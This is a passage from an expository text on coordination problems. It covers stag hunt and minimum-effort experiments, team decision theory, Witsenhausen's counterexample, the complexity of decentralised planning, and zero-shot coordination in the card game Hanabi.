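| Payoff dominance | High | Stag |
| Risk dominance | High | Hare |
| Level-k, from a random level 0 | High | Hare |
| Team reasoning | High | Stag |
| Strong Stackelberg reasoning | High | Stag |

Hare is risk-dominant because it is the better reply to a partner who chooses at random. A level-1 player assumes such a partner and so hunts hare, and every higher level expects hare and replies with hare. Pulford and colleagues count this against level-k theory, because it leaves no level at which players would reach the outcome they both prefer.

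Bacharach allowed for the possibility that some players reason as individuals, so a team reasoner can take into account the danger of hunting stag alone. Suppose that each hunter is a team reasoner with probability *w*, and otherwise hunts hare. If team reasoners hunt stag, the pair's expected total is 8*w*² + 6*w*(1 − *w*) + 4(1 − *w*)². This exceeds the 4 that the pair gets when both hunt hare if *w* is above 1/3. The threshold is lower than the 2/3 that an individual reasoner requires, because a team reasoner also counts the 3 that a partner gets from hunting hare while the stag hunter catches nothing. In a pure common-interest game, both players receive the same payoff, so one player's loss cannot differ from the pair's in this way.

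Talk is also less useful here than in Hi-Lo. Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that in a stag hunt with this structure, a player who intends to hunt hare still gains if the partner hunts stag, earning 3 instead of 2. Players would therefore promise to hunt stag whatever they meant to do, so the promise carries little information. In Hi-Lo, a player who means to choose Low has no reason to announce High.

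### Amsterdam and Nottingham

Hi-Lo and the stag hunt differ in risk as well as in what the theories predict, so the theories are easier to compare where payoffs are identical. *Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) compared them this way in two experiments, one in Amsterdam and one in Nottingham, with questions that researchers have since put to language models. Some participants picked freely, some tried to match each other, and some tried to guess what the pickers had chosen. Including the guessers lets researchers tell whether people trying to match were forecasting other people's tastes or looking for a good joint rule.

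Cognitive hierarchy theory and team reasoning could predict different choices. For example, two players might try to choose the same holiday destination from three sunny islands and one rainy industrial town. Most people asked simply to pick a destination will choose an island, and most people asked to guess someone else's pick will expect that. A player who reasons by cognitive hierarchy starts from those inclinations and chooses the most popular island. A team reasoner looks for a rule that would bring both players to the same place if both followed it. One such rule is "choose the odd one out", which leads to the town even though neither player would want to visit it.

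Bardsley and colleagues ran two similar experiments, but the one in Amsterdam strongly supported team reasoning and the one in Nottingham supported cognitive hierarchy. They also had questionnaires from the participants, and concluded that how people reason depends on the context of the decision. It would therefore be rash to name either theory as the way people coordinate, and there is no single human method against which to judge a machine.

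Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, looked for the conditions that favour each kind of reasoning. Their games had three equilibria, two of which were equivalent, so players could not tell those two apart. Suppose that two options pay 10 for a match and a third pays 9. Players who both aim for 10 have to guess which of the two options to choose, so they can expect only 5 on average, while players who both choose the third option get 9. A team reasoner therefore chooses the 9, just as players facing Hu and colleagues' ten levers should choose the odd lever. A level-1 player assumes that the partner chooses at random, and so picks one of the 10s because its expected payoff is 10/3, compared with 9/3 for the third option.

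Faillo and colleagues found that people were less inclined to reason as a team when the team's best equilibrium paid both players less than either of the others, as the 9 does here, and more inclined to when it divided the payoffs more equally than the others. People seem to find it hard to give up a visibly better prize for one they can agree on. Pulford and colleagues found a similar limit in two experiments on symmetric games with three options. Players' choices were consistent with strong Stackelberg reasoning in a wide variety of games, but tended to follow other criteria when that reasoning led to small payoffs.

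### The minimum-effort game

With more players, even an agreed favourite can be out of reach. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, had groups of 14 to 16 students play a game that works like a stag hunt for a crowd. Each player chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. According to Crawford, who describes the design in detail, each then earned, in dollars,

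0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort)

Everyone earns $1.30 if all players choose 7, and $0.70 if all choose 1. A player who chooses 7 when somebody else has chosen 1 earns only $0.10. Every common level of effort is an equilibrium, because raising effort alone wastes it and lowering effort alone reduces the minimum. After each round, the players learned the lowest effort and played again.

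The experimenters then made effort free, restored its cost, and finally split some of the groups into pairs, which either stayed together or changed every round.

| Condition | Players | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Costly effort | 14–16 | 72% reached effort 1 within ten rounds |
| Free effort | 14–16 | 84% chose 7 at once, 96% by the fifth round |
| Costly effort again | 14–16 | 84% reached effort 1 within five rounds |
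| Costly effort, fixed pairs | 2 | 90% reached effort 7 within seven rounds |
| Costly effort, changing pairs | 2 | No clear trend |

The large groups ended up at the worst equilibrium twice, the second time after nearly everyone had been choosing 7. They understood the game well enough to choose the highest effort when it cost them nothing. Crawford attributes the collapse to strategic uncertainty, meaning doubt about what the others will do.

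Choosing 7 is riskier in a larger group because small doubts about each player add up. Suppose that everyone chooses either 1 or 7. Choosing 7 then pays at least as well on average as choosing 1 only if the probability that all the others choose 7 is at least one half. With one partner, it is enough that the partner is as likely as not to choose 7. With 14 others who decide independently, each must choose 7 with a probability of about 95%, because 0.95¹⁴ is roughly one half.

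The players did not expect this outcome from the start. *Comparing Models of Strategic Thinking* (Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Iriberri, 2009) compared several models with people's first choices in Van Huyck and colleagues' games. Among models that assume an equilibrium plus some random error, payoff dominance fitted better than risk dominance or maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. But first choices in the large groups varied widely, and in a group of 15, one cautious player is enough to make the first minimum low. The others then saw that minimum and adjusted to it.

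In 1991 the same team published a related set of experiments in which a single player had less influence. The payoff depended on the group's median effort, and players did better the closer they were to it. Nearly all the groups, most of which had nine members, agreed completely within five or ten rounds. They settled at their first median, even in versions of the game where a higher one would have paid everyone more. This fits Lewis's account of precedent well, since a group that begins at 5 has a good reason to stay at 5 simply because it began there.

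The collapse in the minimum-effort game may partly reflect risk rather than difficulty coordinating. When effort is costly, the game is an assurance game, not a pure common-interest game, because a player who chooses 1 earns $0.70 while a trusting partner may earn $0.10. When effort is free, everyone in the group receives the same payoff, so the game is one of pure common interest. But that version is too easy to be a good test of coordination, because 7 is never worse than any other choice and players don't need to predict what others will do.

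A middle case would separate the two influences. Effort would stay costly, but every member of a group of 15 would receive the average of the group's earnings. If everyone else chose 1, a lone player who chose 7 would lower everyone's pay by 4 cents, instead of losing 60 cents alone. Choosing 7 would be worthwhile once the probability that all the others choose it reached 1/30, which requires a probability of only about 78% for each of them. Everyone choosing 1 would still be an equilibrium, but if groups ended up there, the fear of paying for other people's caution could not explain it.

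### Where a prisoner's dilemma falls short

Effort that falls round after round in the minimum-effort game can look like free riding in a public goods game, but the incentives differ. When everyone else in the minimum-effort game chooses 7, a player who drops to 6 earns $1.20 instead of $1.30. In the public goods game described earlier, with four players and a multiplier of 2, a player who holds back one unit always gains half a unit. The remedies therefore differ too, and an evaluator who sees only the falling numbers cannot tell which one applies. Players in the minimum-effort game need a reason to trust that everyone will keep up their effort, while players in the public goods game need different incentives or to care more about each other. Reassurance alone would, if anything, make free riding more tempting to someone who wanted to profit from it.

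The prisoner's dilemma is even further from the matching tasks. A player who always cooperates will make the generous choice in a prisoner's dilemma, but may have no idea that a stranger asked to name a year is likely to write 1990. Mehta and colleagues' coordinators had no generous option. They could succeed only by choosing an answer that somebody else would also choose, and the index measures how often members of a group do this.

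However, people carry expectations from one kind of game to the other. Camerer and Knez (2000), in *Increasing Cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemmas by Establishing a Precedent of Efficiency*, found that a precedent of efficient play in a game of the minimum-effort type, with choices from 1 to 7, raised cooperation in a later prisoner's dilemma. A cooperation score can therefore depend on what the players did beforehand as well as on how generous they are. Experiments that give both games to the same players should vary the order, or test some players on the prisoner's dilemma alone.

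## Team theory: acting together on different information

Players in the matching game know everything about their situation except what their partner will do, but members of a working team usually know different things as well. A salesperson knows what customers are asking for, a factory manager knows which machines are broken, and the firm makes a single profit that depends on both their decisions. From the 1950s onwards, the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed a theory of such teams, whose members play pure common-interest games. They published it in 1972 as *Economic Theory of Teams*.

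### Decision rules

Each member of a team makes an observation and then a decision. The team's payoff depends on all the decisions and on the state of the world, which no member may know in full. Before observing anything, the members agree on a decision rule for each member, which assigns a decision to every observation that member could make. For example, a factory manager's rule might be to order overtime whenever more than two machines are down. The best rules give the team the highest expected payoff, averaged over everything the members might observe.

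Radner's *The Application of Linear Programming to Team Decision Problems* (1959) treats the choice of what members observe as part of the team's decision problem. For example, a firm may need to decide whether a weekly call between the salesperson and the factory manager is worth paying for.

A set of rules is team-optimal if no other set has a lower expected cost. It is person-by-person optimal if no member can lower the expected cost by changing their own rule alone. Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2025), in *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure*, give formal versions of both definitions. For a team of two, let *J*(*g_1*, *g_2*) be the expected cost when the members use rules *g_1* and *g_2*. Then the pair (*g_1*, *g_2*) is

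- team-optimal if *J*(*g_1*, *g_2*) ≤ *J*(*h_1*, *h_2*) for all rules *h_1* and *h_2*
- person-by-person optimal if *J*(*g_1*, *g_2*) ≤ *J*(*h_1*, *g_2*) for every *h_1*, and *J*(*g_1*, *g_2*) ≤ *J*(*g_1*, *h_2*) for every *h_2*

When everyone has the same payoff, a person-by-person optimum is an equilibrium. Team-optimal rules are always person-by-person optimal, but some person-by-person optima are worse for the team, such as both players choosing Low in Hi-Lo. Improving a team one member at a time can therefore lead to a poor result, because the method stops at the first person-by-person optimum it reaches.

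### When improving one member at a time is enough

Radner's 1962 journal article *Team Decision Problems*, which began as a discussion paper by Radner and Marschak (1955), gave conditions under which the two kinds of optimum coincide. *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018) restates the theorem for static teams, in which no member's decision affects what another member observes. The cost must be convex in the decisions, meaning that a compromise halfway between two joint decisions never costs more than the average of the two, and differentiable, meaning that it has no kinks. The theorem also requires local finiteness, which roughly means that small changes to the rules must not make the expected cost infinite. Under these conditions, rules that no member can improve alone are the best the team can do. Gupta, Yüksel and colleagues, in a 2015 paper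 on when optimal team policies exist, add that if the cost is strictly convex, only one set of rules is person-by-person optimal.

Smoothness matters because the effect of a small joint change on a smooth cost is the sum of the effects of the members' separate changes. If no separate change helps, no small joint change does either, and convexity extends this to large changes. At a kink, the effects no longer add up. In the minimum-effort game with averaged earnings, the lowest effort in the group has a kink wherever all efforts are equal, so the group can get stuck at any common level of effort even though the cost is convex.

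Later work relaxed Radner's conditions. Krainak and colleagues dropped the local finiteness requirement in 1982, and *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* (2016) covers costs that become convex only after averaging over what the members cannot observe.

### Two readings of one quantity

Suppose two branches of a firm each set a production target. Demand is *t*, measured as a deviation from its usual level, and it follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Branch *i* sees a reading *y_i*, which is *t* plus normally distributed noise with variance 1. The noise in one reading is independent of *t* and of the noise in the other. Each branch chooses a target *u_i*, and the firm loses money if the targets miss demand or differ from each other:

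cost = (*u_1* − *t*)² + (*u_2* − *t*)² + (*u_1* − *u_2*)²

Suppose that both branches multiply their reading by the same number *a*. A branch's error is then *a* × *y_i* − *t*, which equals (*a* − 1) × *t* plus *a* times the noise. Since demand and noise are independent and have variance 1, the expected squared error is (1 − *a*)² + *a*². The difference between the targets is *a* times the difference between the two noises, and its expected square is 2*a*². Adding two errors and one difference gives

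expected cost = 2(1 − *a*)² + 4*a*²

The total cost is lowest where its slope, −4(1 − *a*) + 8*a*, is zero, which gives *a* = 1/3 and a cost of 2 × 4/9 + 4 × 1/9 = 4/3. A branch that wanted only to estimate demand would instead set *a* to 1/2, because half the variance of its reading comes from demand and half from noise. If both branches did this, the cost would be 2 × 1/4 + 4 × 1/4 = 1.5.

The team therefore does better when each branch reports less than its best guess. The smaller multiplier raises each branch's expected squared error from 1/2 to 5/9, but lowers the expected squared difference between the targets from 1/2 to 2/9.

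The calculation so far compares only rules that multiply the reading by a common number, but no other rule does better than multiplying by 1/3. If a branch has a reading of 6 and its partner uses the multiplier 1/3, the branch's best guess of both demand and the partner's reading is 3, so it expects the partner to choose 1. Its best target is midway between the expected demand and the partner's expected target, which is 2, or one third of its reading. The same reasoning works for any reading, so neither branch can do better by changing only its own rule. Because the cost is smooth and strictly convex and the team is static, Radner's theorem then implies that the rule is team-optimal. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* recounts Radner's result that linear rules are optimal whenever the random variables are normal and the cost is quadratic.

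If the branches pool their readings, both can choose (*y_1* + *y_2*)/3, the best estimate from two readings. Each target then has an expected squared error of 1/3, and the targets never differ, so the cost is 2/3. The table also shows some intermediate cases.

| What the branches see | Rule | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Both choose 0 | 2 |
| One private reading each | Own best estimate, *y_i*/2 | 3/2 |
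| One private reading each | Team-optimal, *y_i*/3 | 4/3 |
| The same single reading | Both choose half of it | 1 |
| Branch 1 sees *y_1*, branch 2 sees both | *y_1*/2 for branch 1, (5*y_1* + 2*y_2*)/12 for branch 2 | 11/12 |
| Both readings | (*y_1* + *y_2*)/3 | 2/3 |

The gap between 4/3 and 2/3 is the loss due to dispersed information. Skill and goodwill cannot remove it while the readings stay private. Two branches that share a single reading do better than two branches with a private reading each, even though they have half as much data. One message from branch 1 to branch 2 recovers 5/8 of the loss.

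The fair standard on this task for agents that cannot talk is 4/3. An evaluator who scored them against the pooled result would find that even perfect partners had twice the pooled cost, and might conclude that they coordinate badly. A pair that scores 3/2 is making a teamwork mistake, because each agent estimates demand well but ignores the cost of disagreement.

### Actions that carry information

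In a static team, nobody's decision changes what anyone else sees. In 1968 the mathematician Hans Witsenhausen published a two-decision problem that shows how much harder team problems become without that assumption.

A point starts at a random position *x_0*, which follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 25. The first member sees this position exactly and can move the point by *u_1*, which adds a penalty of 0.04 × *u_1*². The second member sees the new position, *x_1* = *x_0* + *u_1*, only through noise with variance 1, and then chooses *u_2* without any penalty for the choice itself. The team also receives a penalty equal to the squared difference between *x_1* and *u_2*. Only the member with exact information is therefore penalized for acting. These numbers are the standard benchmark, and many researchers have tried to find the lowest total penalty for them.

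Two simple plans give about the same expected loss. If the first member does nothing, the loss is the expected squared error of the second member's best estimate, which is 25/26, or about 0.962. If the first member always moves the point to 0, the second member knows where it is, but the move adds an expected loss of 0.04 × 25 = 1. Linear rules, which move the point by a fixed proportion of its starting position, barely improve on these plans. *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* (Zhu and Başar, 2026) shows that the best linear rule has an expected loss of exactly 0.96.

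Witsenhausen's alternative was to move the point to +5 if it starts above 0 and to −5 if it starts below. The second member then only has to tell apart two positions 10 units from each other. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, so mistakes are extremely rare. The average penalty for moving the point is about 0.404, which is nearly all of the total penalty. Zhu and Başar give a short proof that using +4 and −4 brings the total below 0.3742.

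More positions help further because the first member can then move the point to a nearby position. In 2001 Lee, Lau and Ho found a good rule that resembles a staircase with seven steps, at roughly 0, ±6.5, ±13.2 and ±19.9. The steps are far enough apart for the second member to distinguish them through the noise. Slightly sloping steps worked better than flat ones.

| First member's rule | Expected cost |
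|---|---|
| Move the point to 0 | 1 |
| Do nothing | 0.9615 |
| Best linear rule | 0.96 |
| Two positions, ±5 | 0.4043 |
| Neural network (Baglietto and colleagues, 2001) | 0.1735 |
| Sloping seven-step staircase (Lee, Lau and Ho, 2001) | 0.1673 |
| General numerical solver (Tseng, 2019) | 0.1669 |

*The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Lu and Li, 2026) recomputes the cost for the two positions. The neural network and staircase figures come from the comparison by Telsang and colleagues, and the last figure comes from *A Generic Solver for Unconstrained Control Problems with Integral Functional Objectives* (Tseng, 2019).

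The first member's move changes the position and also affects how easily the second member can identify it. A linear rule makes this hard because it only stretches or shrinks the whole range of positions, while a staircase rule leaves gaps between positions that noise rarely crosses. Similarly, people park a borrowed car in an obvious spot so that its owner will find it.

The cost in Witsenhausen's problem is convex and quadratic in the decisions, and all the random quantities are normal, as in the example of the two branches. Radner's result fails only because the first decision affects the second observation. Ho and Chu proved in 1972 that linear rules remain optimal in dynamic teams whose information is partially nested. Gupta and colleagues explain that this means that whenever one member's action affects what another member learns, the second member also has access to the first one's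 information. If the second member in Witsenhausen's problem could see *x_0*, the first could do nothing, the second could choose *u_2* = *x_0*, and the cost would be 0. The entire remaining cost of 0.167 is therefore a loss from dispersed information.

Grover and Sahai (2010), in *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?*, argue that the core difficulty remains even when teammates can send messages over a separate channel. They also study versions with bounded noise and versions in which an adversary chooses the disturbance. In both, staircase-like rules can beat linear ones by an arbitrarily large factor.

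In 2026, Lu and Li settled the decades-old question of exactly when a linear rule is optimal in the original problem. If the standard deviation of the starting position is at most half that of the noise, a linear rule is always optimal. With a larger spread, it is optimal only if the penalty for moving the point is high enough. In the benchmark case, the penalty per squared unit of movement would have to be about 3.9 instead of 0.04. Below that threshold, the first member's best rule is nonlinear and cannot be written exactly as a finite formula built from powers, exponentials and logarithms. A staircase with finitely many steps can come close to this rule but never equals it.

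### Teams that act over many steps

Most tasks involve more than two decisions. The standard model for them is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* defines it by seven components:

- a set of agents
- a set of states that the world can be in
- a set of actions for each agent
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and everyone's actions
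- one reward for the whole team, which depends on the state and the actions
- a set of observations for each agent
- the probability of each combination of observations

At every step, each agent chooses an action using only its own past observations and actions. The world then changes, the team collects its reward, and each agent receives a new observation. The card game Hanabi fits this model, as does a group of warehouse robots that each see only the nearest shelves.

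An agent that works alone under uncertainty can summarise its history in a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state, and choose its next action from that. A team member generally has no such summary, because its best action also depends on what its teammates have seen and how they will respond, and their best actions depend in turn on what it has seen. A team's plan therefore has to specify what each agent does after every possible sequence of observations.

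The number of such plans grows very quickly with the number of steps. Suppose an agent has two actions and can make two different observations after each step. Over three steps, its plan must cover one situation at the first step, two at the second and four at the third, so there are seven choices and 2⁷ = 128 possible plans. Over five steps there are 31 choices and about 2 billion plans, and a planner for two such agents must choose among more than 4 × 10¹⁸ pairs of plans. Over ten steps, each agent has 2¹⁰²³ plans, or about 9 × 10³⁰⁷.

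Counting plans does not prove that the problem is hard, because an algorithm might solve it without checking every plan. Complexity theorists instead measure difficulty by how the time needed by the best possible algorithm grows with the size of the problem. They generally regard a problem as tractable if it can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

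John Tsitsiklis and Michael Athans proved in 1985 that even the static team problem, in which each member makes a single decision, is NP-hard in general. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most researchers doubt that such an algorithm exists, though nobody has ruled it out. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, by Goldman and Zilberstein, cites a proof by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis that a simple problem for two agents is already NP-hard when one has two actions and the other has three. The static problem is easy for a single decision maker, who can find the best action for each observation separately, but in a team the best action for one observation depends on the partner's entire rule for choosing actions.

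The result for Dec-POMDPs is stronger. Bernstein and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002) that planning for a fixed number of steps is NEXP-complete for two or more agents. NEXP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time, and the complete problems are the hardest in that class. Some problems in NEXP provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so the complete problems have none either. The proof that no fast general method exists for planning a team's actions therefore depends on no unproved assumption. Nobody has proved the same for a single agent with the same partial view of the world.

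Planning can be hard even when a team's members have all the information between them. Bernstein and colleagues also considered teams whose members could work out the exact state by combining their observations. Planning for such a team is still NEXP-complete with three or more agents. With no limit on the number of steps, some versions of the planning problem have no algorithm that solves them, even for one agent.

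### An imaginary coordinator

The prospects are better when team members share some of their information. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) shows how to turn such a team's problem into one for a single decision maker.

Suppose two inspectors each test a machine every morning and get a result, "good" or "bad". Each must immediately decide whether to stop their part of the production line, and they exchange results in the evening. After the tenth morning's test, each inspector knows their own ten results and their partner's first nine. The 18 results from the first nine days are common information because both inspectors have them, while each inspector's tenth result is still private.

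The method introduces an imaginary coordinator who sees only the common information. Each inspector's action should depend on that day's private result, which the coordinator cannot see, so the coordinator gives each inspector a prescription that states an action for every possible result. One prescription is "stop if your result is bad, otherwise continue". With two results and two actions, each inspector has four possible prescriptions, so the coordinator has 16 pairs to choose from on the tenth morning, the same number as on the first.

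Because the coordinator is a single decision maker, it can use a belief, here a probability for each combination of the machine's condition and the private results. Dynamic programming then finds the best prescriptions by working backwards from the last day. Nobody has to play the coordinator in practice, because both inspectors have the common information and each can work out the prescriptions and apply their own.

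The 2013 tutorial *Decentralized stochastic control* notes that researchers had used versions of this idea for particular patterns of sharing, such as sharing after a delay. Nayyar and colleagues covered many of those patterns with one model. Their method also finds team-optimal plans, whereas improving one member's rule at a time may stop at a person-by-person optimum.

The complexity result still holds under this approach. If the inspectors never exchanged results, their private information would grow daily, and by the tenth morning each would have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible private histories and 2¹⁰²⁴ possible prescriptions. Using a coordinator would move the difficulty from the number of histories to the number of prescriptions. The method helps most when members share information regularly and keep little of it private, which is one reason to have agents report often, even when their reports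 look routine.

### Planning a team and meeting a stranger

A worst-case result means that no fast method solves every problem of a given type, but a particular card game or warehouse may not be among the hard cases. Goldman and Zilberstein identify several easier classes. For instance, suppose two robots work in separate rooms, neither affects events or observations in the other's room, and together they could work out the full state. Planning for them is NP-complete, which is easier than NEXP-complete as far as anyone knows. If they also have a single shared goal and every action carries the same penalty, a polynomial-time algorithm exists.

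Teams also don't need a perfect plan. Nobody can write down the optimal rule for Witsenhausen's benchmark, but several numerical methods have reached costs of about 0.167, a large improvement on 0.96. When agents do badly in a Dec-POMDP, it would be wrong to blame NEXP-completeness before checking whether some simple plan does much better.

The more important limit for the study of cooperation is that these results concern a planner who chooses everyone's rules in advance. Such a planner can solve the matching game by telling both players to choose A, but for two strangers the game is as hard as a two-option game can be. Complexity theory therefore measures a different kind of difficulty from that of zero-shot coordination.

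Either kind of difficulty can occur without the other. In the example of the branches, two strangers could solve the team's problem separately and both arrive at the multiplier 1/3, because it is the only optimum. They would need the same understanding of the task and some confidence in each other's reasoning, but no convention. If one of them used 1/2 by mistake, the expected cost would rise only from 1.33 to 1.44.

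Witsenhausen's problem is less forgiving, even when the first member is limited to linear rules. Zhu and Başar show that the benchmark has two best linear plans, each with a cost of 0.96. In one, the first member removes about 4% of the point's displacement and leaves the rest to the second. In the other, the first removes about 96%. Two strangers could therefore each choose a best linear plan and still fail to match. If the first follows the 4% plan while the second expects the 96% plan, neither corrects much of the displacement and the cost is about 21. If the first follows the 96% plan while the second expects the 4% plan, both try to correct it and the cost is about 1.84.

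Strangers can also fail because they disagree slightly about the facts. Zhu and Başar extended the problem to a chain of three members and searched numerically for the best linear plan. When the variance of the starting position was below about 21.9, the first member did nearly all the work in the best plan they found. Between 21.9 and 28.2, the first two members shared the work, and above 28.2 the last member did almost all of it. Two designers who estimated the variance at 21 and 22 would therefore build agents for quite different divisions of labour.

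## Hanabi: inferring what a partner means

In the card game Hanabi, players share one score and see everybody's cards except their own. The game combines two difficulties that appeared separately in the earlier examples. Each player has information the others need, like the members of a firm, and the players must also agree on what their signals mean, like drivers choosing a side of the road. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster et al., 2019) proposed the game as a benchmark for artificial intelligence, and much of the research on cooperating with unfamiliar partners has used it since.

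### The rules and one hint

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. Two to five players hold four or five cards each and try to build a stack in every colour, in order from 1 to 5. On each turn, a player does one of the following:

- give a hint, which points out all of one teammate's cards of a chosen colour or rank and costs one of the team's eight hint tokens
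- discard a card and draw another, which recovers a token
- play a card, which extends a stack if it comes next in order and otherwise costs the team one of its three lives

The team scores one point for each card on the stacks, so the maximum is 25, although some shuffles make 25 impossible. Under the published rules, a team that loses all three lives scores 0. Many researchers let such a team keep its points instead, so two papers can report very different scores for the same play.

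Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints: the initial eight, 17 from discards and four from completed stacks. That is too few to tell players both the colour and the rank of all 25 cards they need to play. Good players therefore have to infer more from a hint than its literal content.

Suppose Ann, Bob and Cara take turns in that order, in an example adapted from Bard and colleagues. Nobody has played a red or blue card yet. Bob holds a red 1 and Cara holds a blue 1, and Ann tells Bob which of his cards is red. Three of the ten red cards are 1s, so if Bob considers only the hint's literal meaning and ignores the cards he can see, his card has a 30% chance of being playable. But Ann spent a token on this hint when she could have told Cara about the blue 1. Bob infers that his red card is probably playable now, which would make it a red 1.

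Bayes' rule shows how much he can learn this way. If Bob thinks Ann would give this hint with probability 0.9 when the card is a 1 and 0.1 when it is not, then

probability that the card is a 1 = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.79

If Bob believed that Ann picked her hints at random, the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 would instead be equal, and his estimate would stay at 30%. So the same hint can justify playing the card or leaving it alone, depending on how Bob thinks Ann chooses her hints.

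Experienced players go further with a move called the finesse. Suppose Cara also holds a red 2, the next card needed on the white stack is the 2, and Ann tells Cara that she has a 2. Cara will assume it is the white 2 and try to play it. Bob can see that the card is red, so he realises that the team will lose a life unless somebody plays the red 1 first. He concludes that he must be holding it, probably as his newest card, and plays it. Cara then successfully plays her red 2, believing it is white. Ann's one token gets two cards played, but only because Bob worked out what she expected him to think about Cara's mistake.

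### High scores from private codes

A team can also score well without any of this reasoning. HatBot, a rule-based program that Bard and colleagues describe, treats hints in a five-player game as numbers. Each player can play or discard any of their four cards, so there are eight possible actions, numbered 0 to 7. The player giving the hint works out the best action for each of the four teammates, adds up the numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by 8. There are also eight kinds of hint (colour or rank for each of four teammates), so the choice of hint can convey that remainder.

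If the recommended actions are 3, 5, 1 and 6, the sum is 15, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 8. The teammate whose number is 5 can see the other three hands and work out that their numbers add up to 10, which leaves a remainder of 2. Subtracting 2 from 7 gives 5. All four teammates can work out what to do from a single hint, almost regardless of which cards it pointed at. A newcomer who took the hint literally would not know which action it recommended.

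| Agent | Type | Two players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot | Hand-written rules | 22.99 | 20.25 |
| WTFWThat | Hand-written code similar to HatBot's | 19.45 | 24.89 |
| Rainbow | Learned from 100 million turns | 20.64 | 15.26 |
| ACHA | Learned from 20 billion turns | 22.73 | 16.80 |
| BAD | Learned, with explicit tracking of beliefs | 23.92 | – |

Bard and colleagues reported these scores for self-play. When they mixed agents from separate training runs of Rainbow or of ACHA, the teams scored only slightly above zero.

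Learned agents fail with unfamiliar partners because they invent their own codes. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a pair that uses a hint about blue to mean "play your first card from the left". Hu and colleagues found a real case among agents trained with the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the strongest learning method for the game. One agent used a hint about a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner from another training run took it to mean "play your second card".

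To measure the damage, they trained twelve agents with each of four methods, one for each combination of four network designs and three random seeds, and then paired agents trained with the same method.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

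The four methods scored about the same in self-play, so those scores alone did not show which methods were better. The extra task was to predict whether each of the agent's own cards was playable. It did not directly involve strangers, but it encouraged agents to rely on the literal meaning of hints.

### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues proposed Other-Play, a method that prevents agents from relying on arbitrary labels. They illustrate it with a lever game in which nine identical levers give a reward of 1 and a tenth gives 0.9.

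Before each round of training, Other-Play randomly relabels the nine identical levers for each player. The plan "pull lever 3" earns 1 in ordinary self-play, but only 0.11 on average when the partner's lever 3 could be any of the nine. The tenth lever keeps its label, so the plan "pull the tenth lever" still earns 0.9, and the agent learns that plan instead.

In general, Other-Play looks for the pair of policies with the highest value of

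average over all symmetries φ of *J*(*π_1*, φ(*π_2*))

where a policy *π* is an agent's complete rule for choosing actions, *J* is the expected score, and a symmetry φ is a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. Hu and colleagues proved that if one designer uses Other-Play, the other can do no better than to use it too, as long as nothing distinguishes the labels. People usually have more to go on. Two friends facing ten numbered levers might well choose lever 1, a focal point that Other-Play ignores on purpose.

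In Hanabi, the symmetries are the 120 ways of rearranging the five colours. During training, a hint that one agent sees as blue may look green to its partner, so a code such as "blue means play your first card" stops working. A hint's literal content is unaffected, because cards that share a colour still share one after the relabelling. Some private codes also still work, such as one Other-Play agent's use of a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

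The method has two further limits. First, the designer must know the symmetries beforehand, which is easy for playing cards but not for every task. In the kitchen game Overcooked, for example, they depend on the kitchen's layout (*OvercookedV2*, 2025). Second, relabelling sometimes leaves several incompatible plans. Suppose two strangers choose between two identical levers, see the result and choose again. If they matched the first time, they could both stay or both switch, and "stay" and "switch" mean the same thing however one labels the levers. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* uses a two-stage lever game to show that Other-Play needs an additional rule for breaking such ties.

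### Off-Belief Learning

*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) attacks private codes from another direction, through the beliefs that make them work. Bob's 79% came from his assumptions about how Ann chooses her hints. Agents that learn together develop such assumptions jointly, and the assumptions can be as arbitrary as the codes. The method replaces them with assumptions that any designer could reproduce:

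1. Start with a policy that ignores the cards, such as choosing moves at random.
2. Train a model to estimate the hidden cards as if all past moves had come from that policy.
3. Train a new policy to make the best moves given those estimates, on the assumption that everyone will follow the new policy from now on.
4. Repeat the process with the new policy as the starting point.

At the first level, Bob treats Ann's past hints as random, so he learns only their literal content and his estimate stays at 30%. Researchers call such a policy grounded. A first-level Ann still tries to score, so she tends to give hints about cards that Bob can soon use. At the second level, Bob assumes that his hints came from a first-level Ann, so he can again infer that the red card is probably useful. Each level's conventions follow from the level below, so separate training runs should arrive at roughly the same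 ones.

Off-Belief Learning resembles the level-k theories of human reasoning, which Hu and colleagues had already tried in Hanabi without getting high cross-play scores. A level-1 player in those theories expects its partner to keep choosing at random, which leaves little point in planning with that partner in Hanabi, whereas Off-Belief Learning treats only past moves as random.

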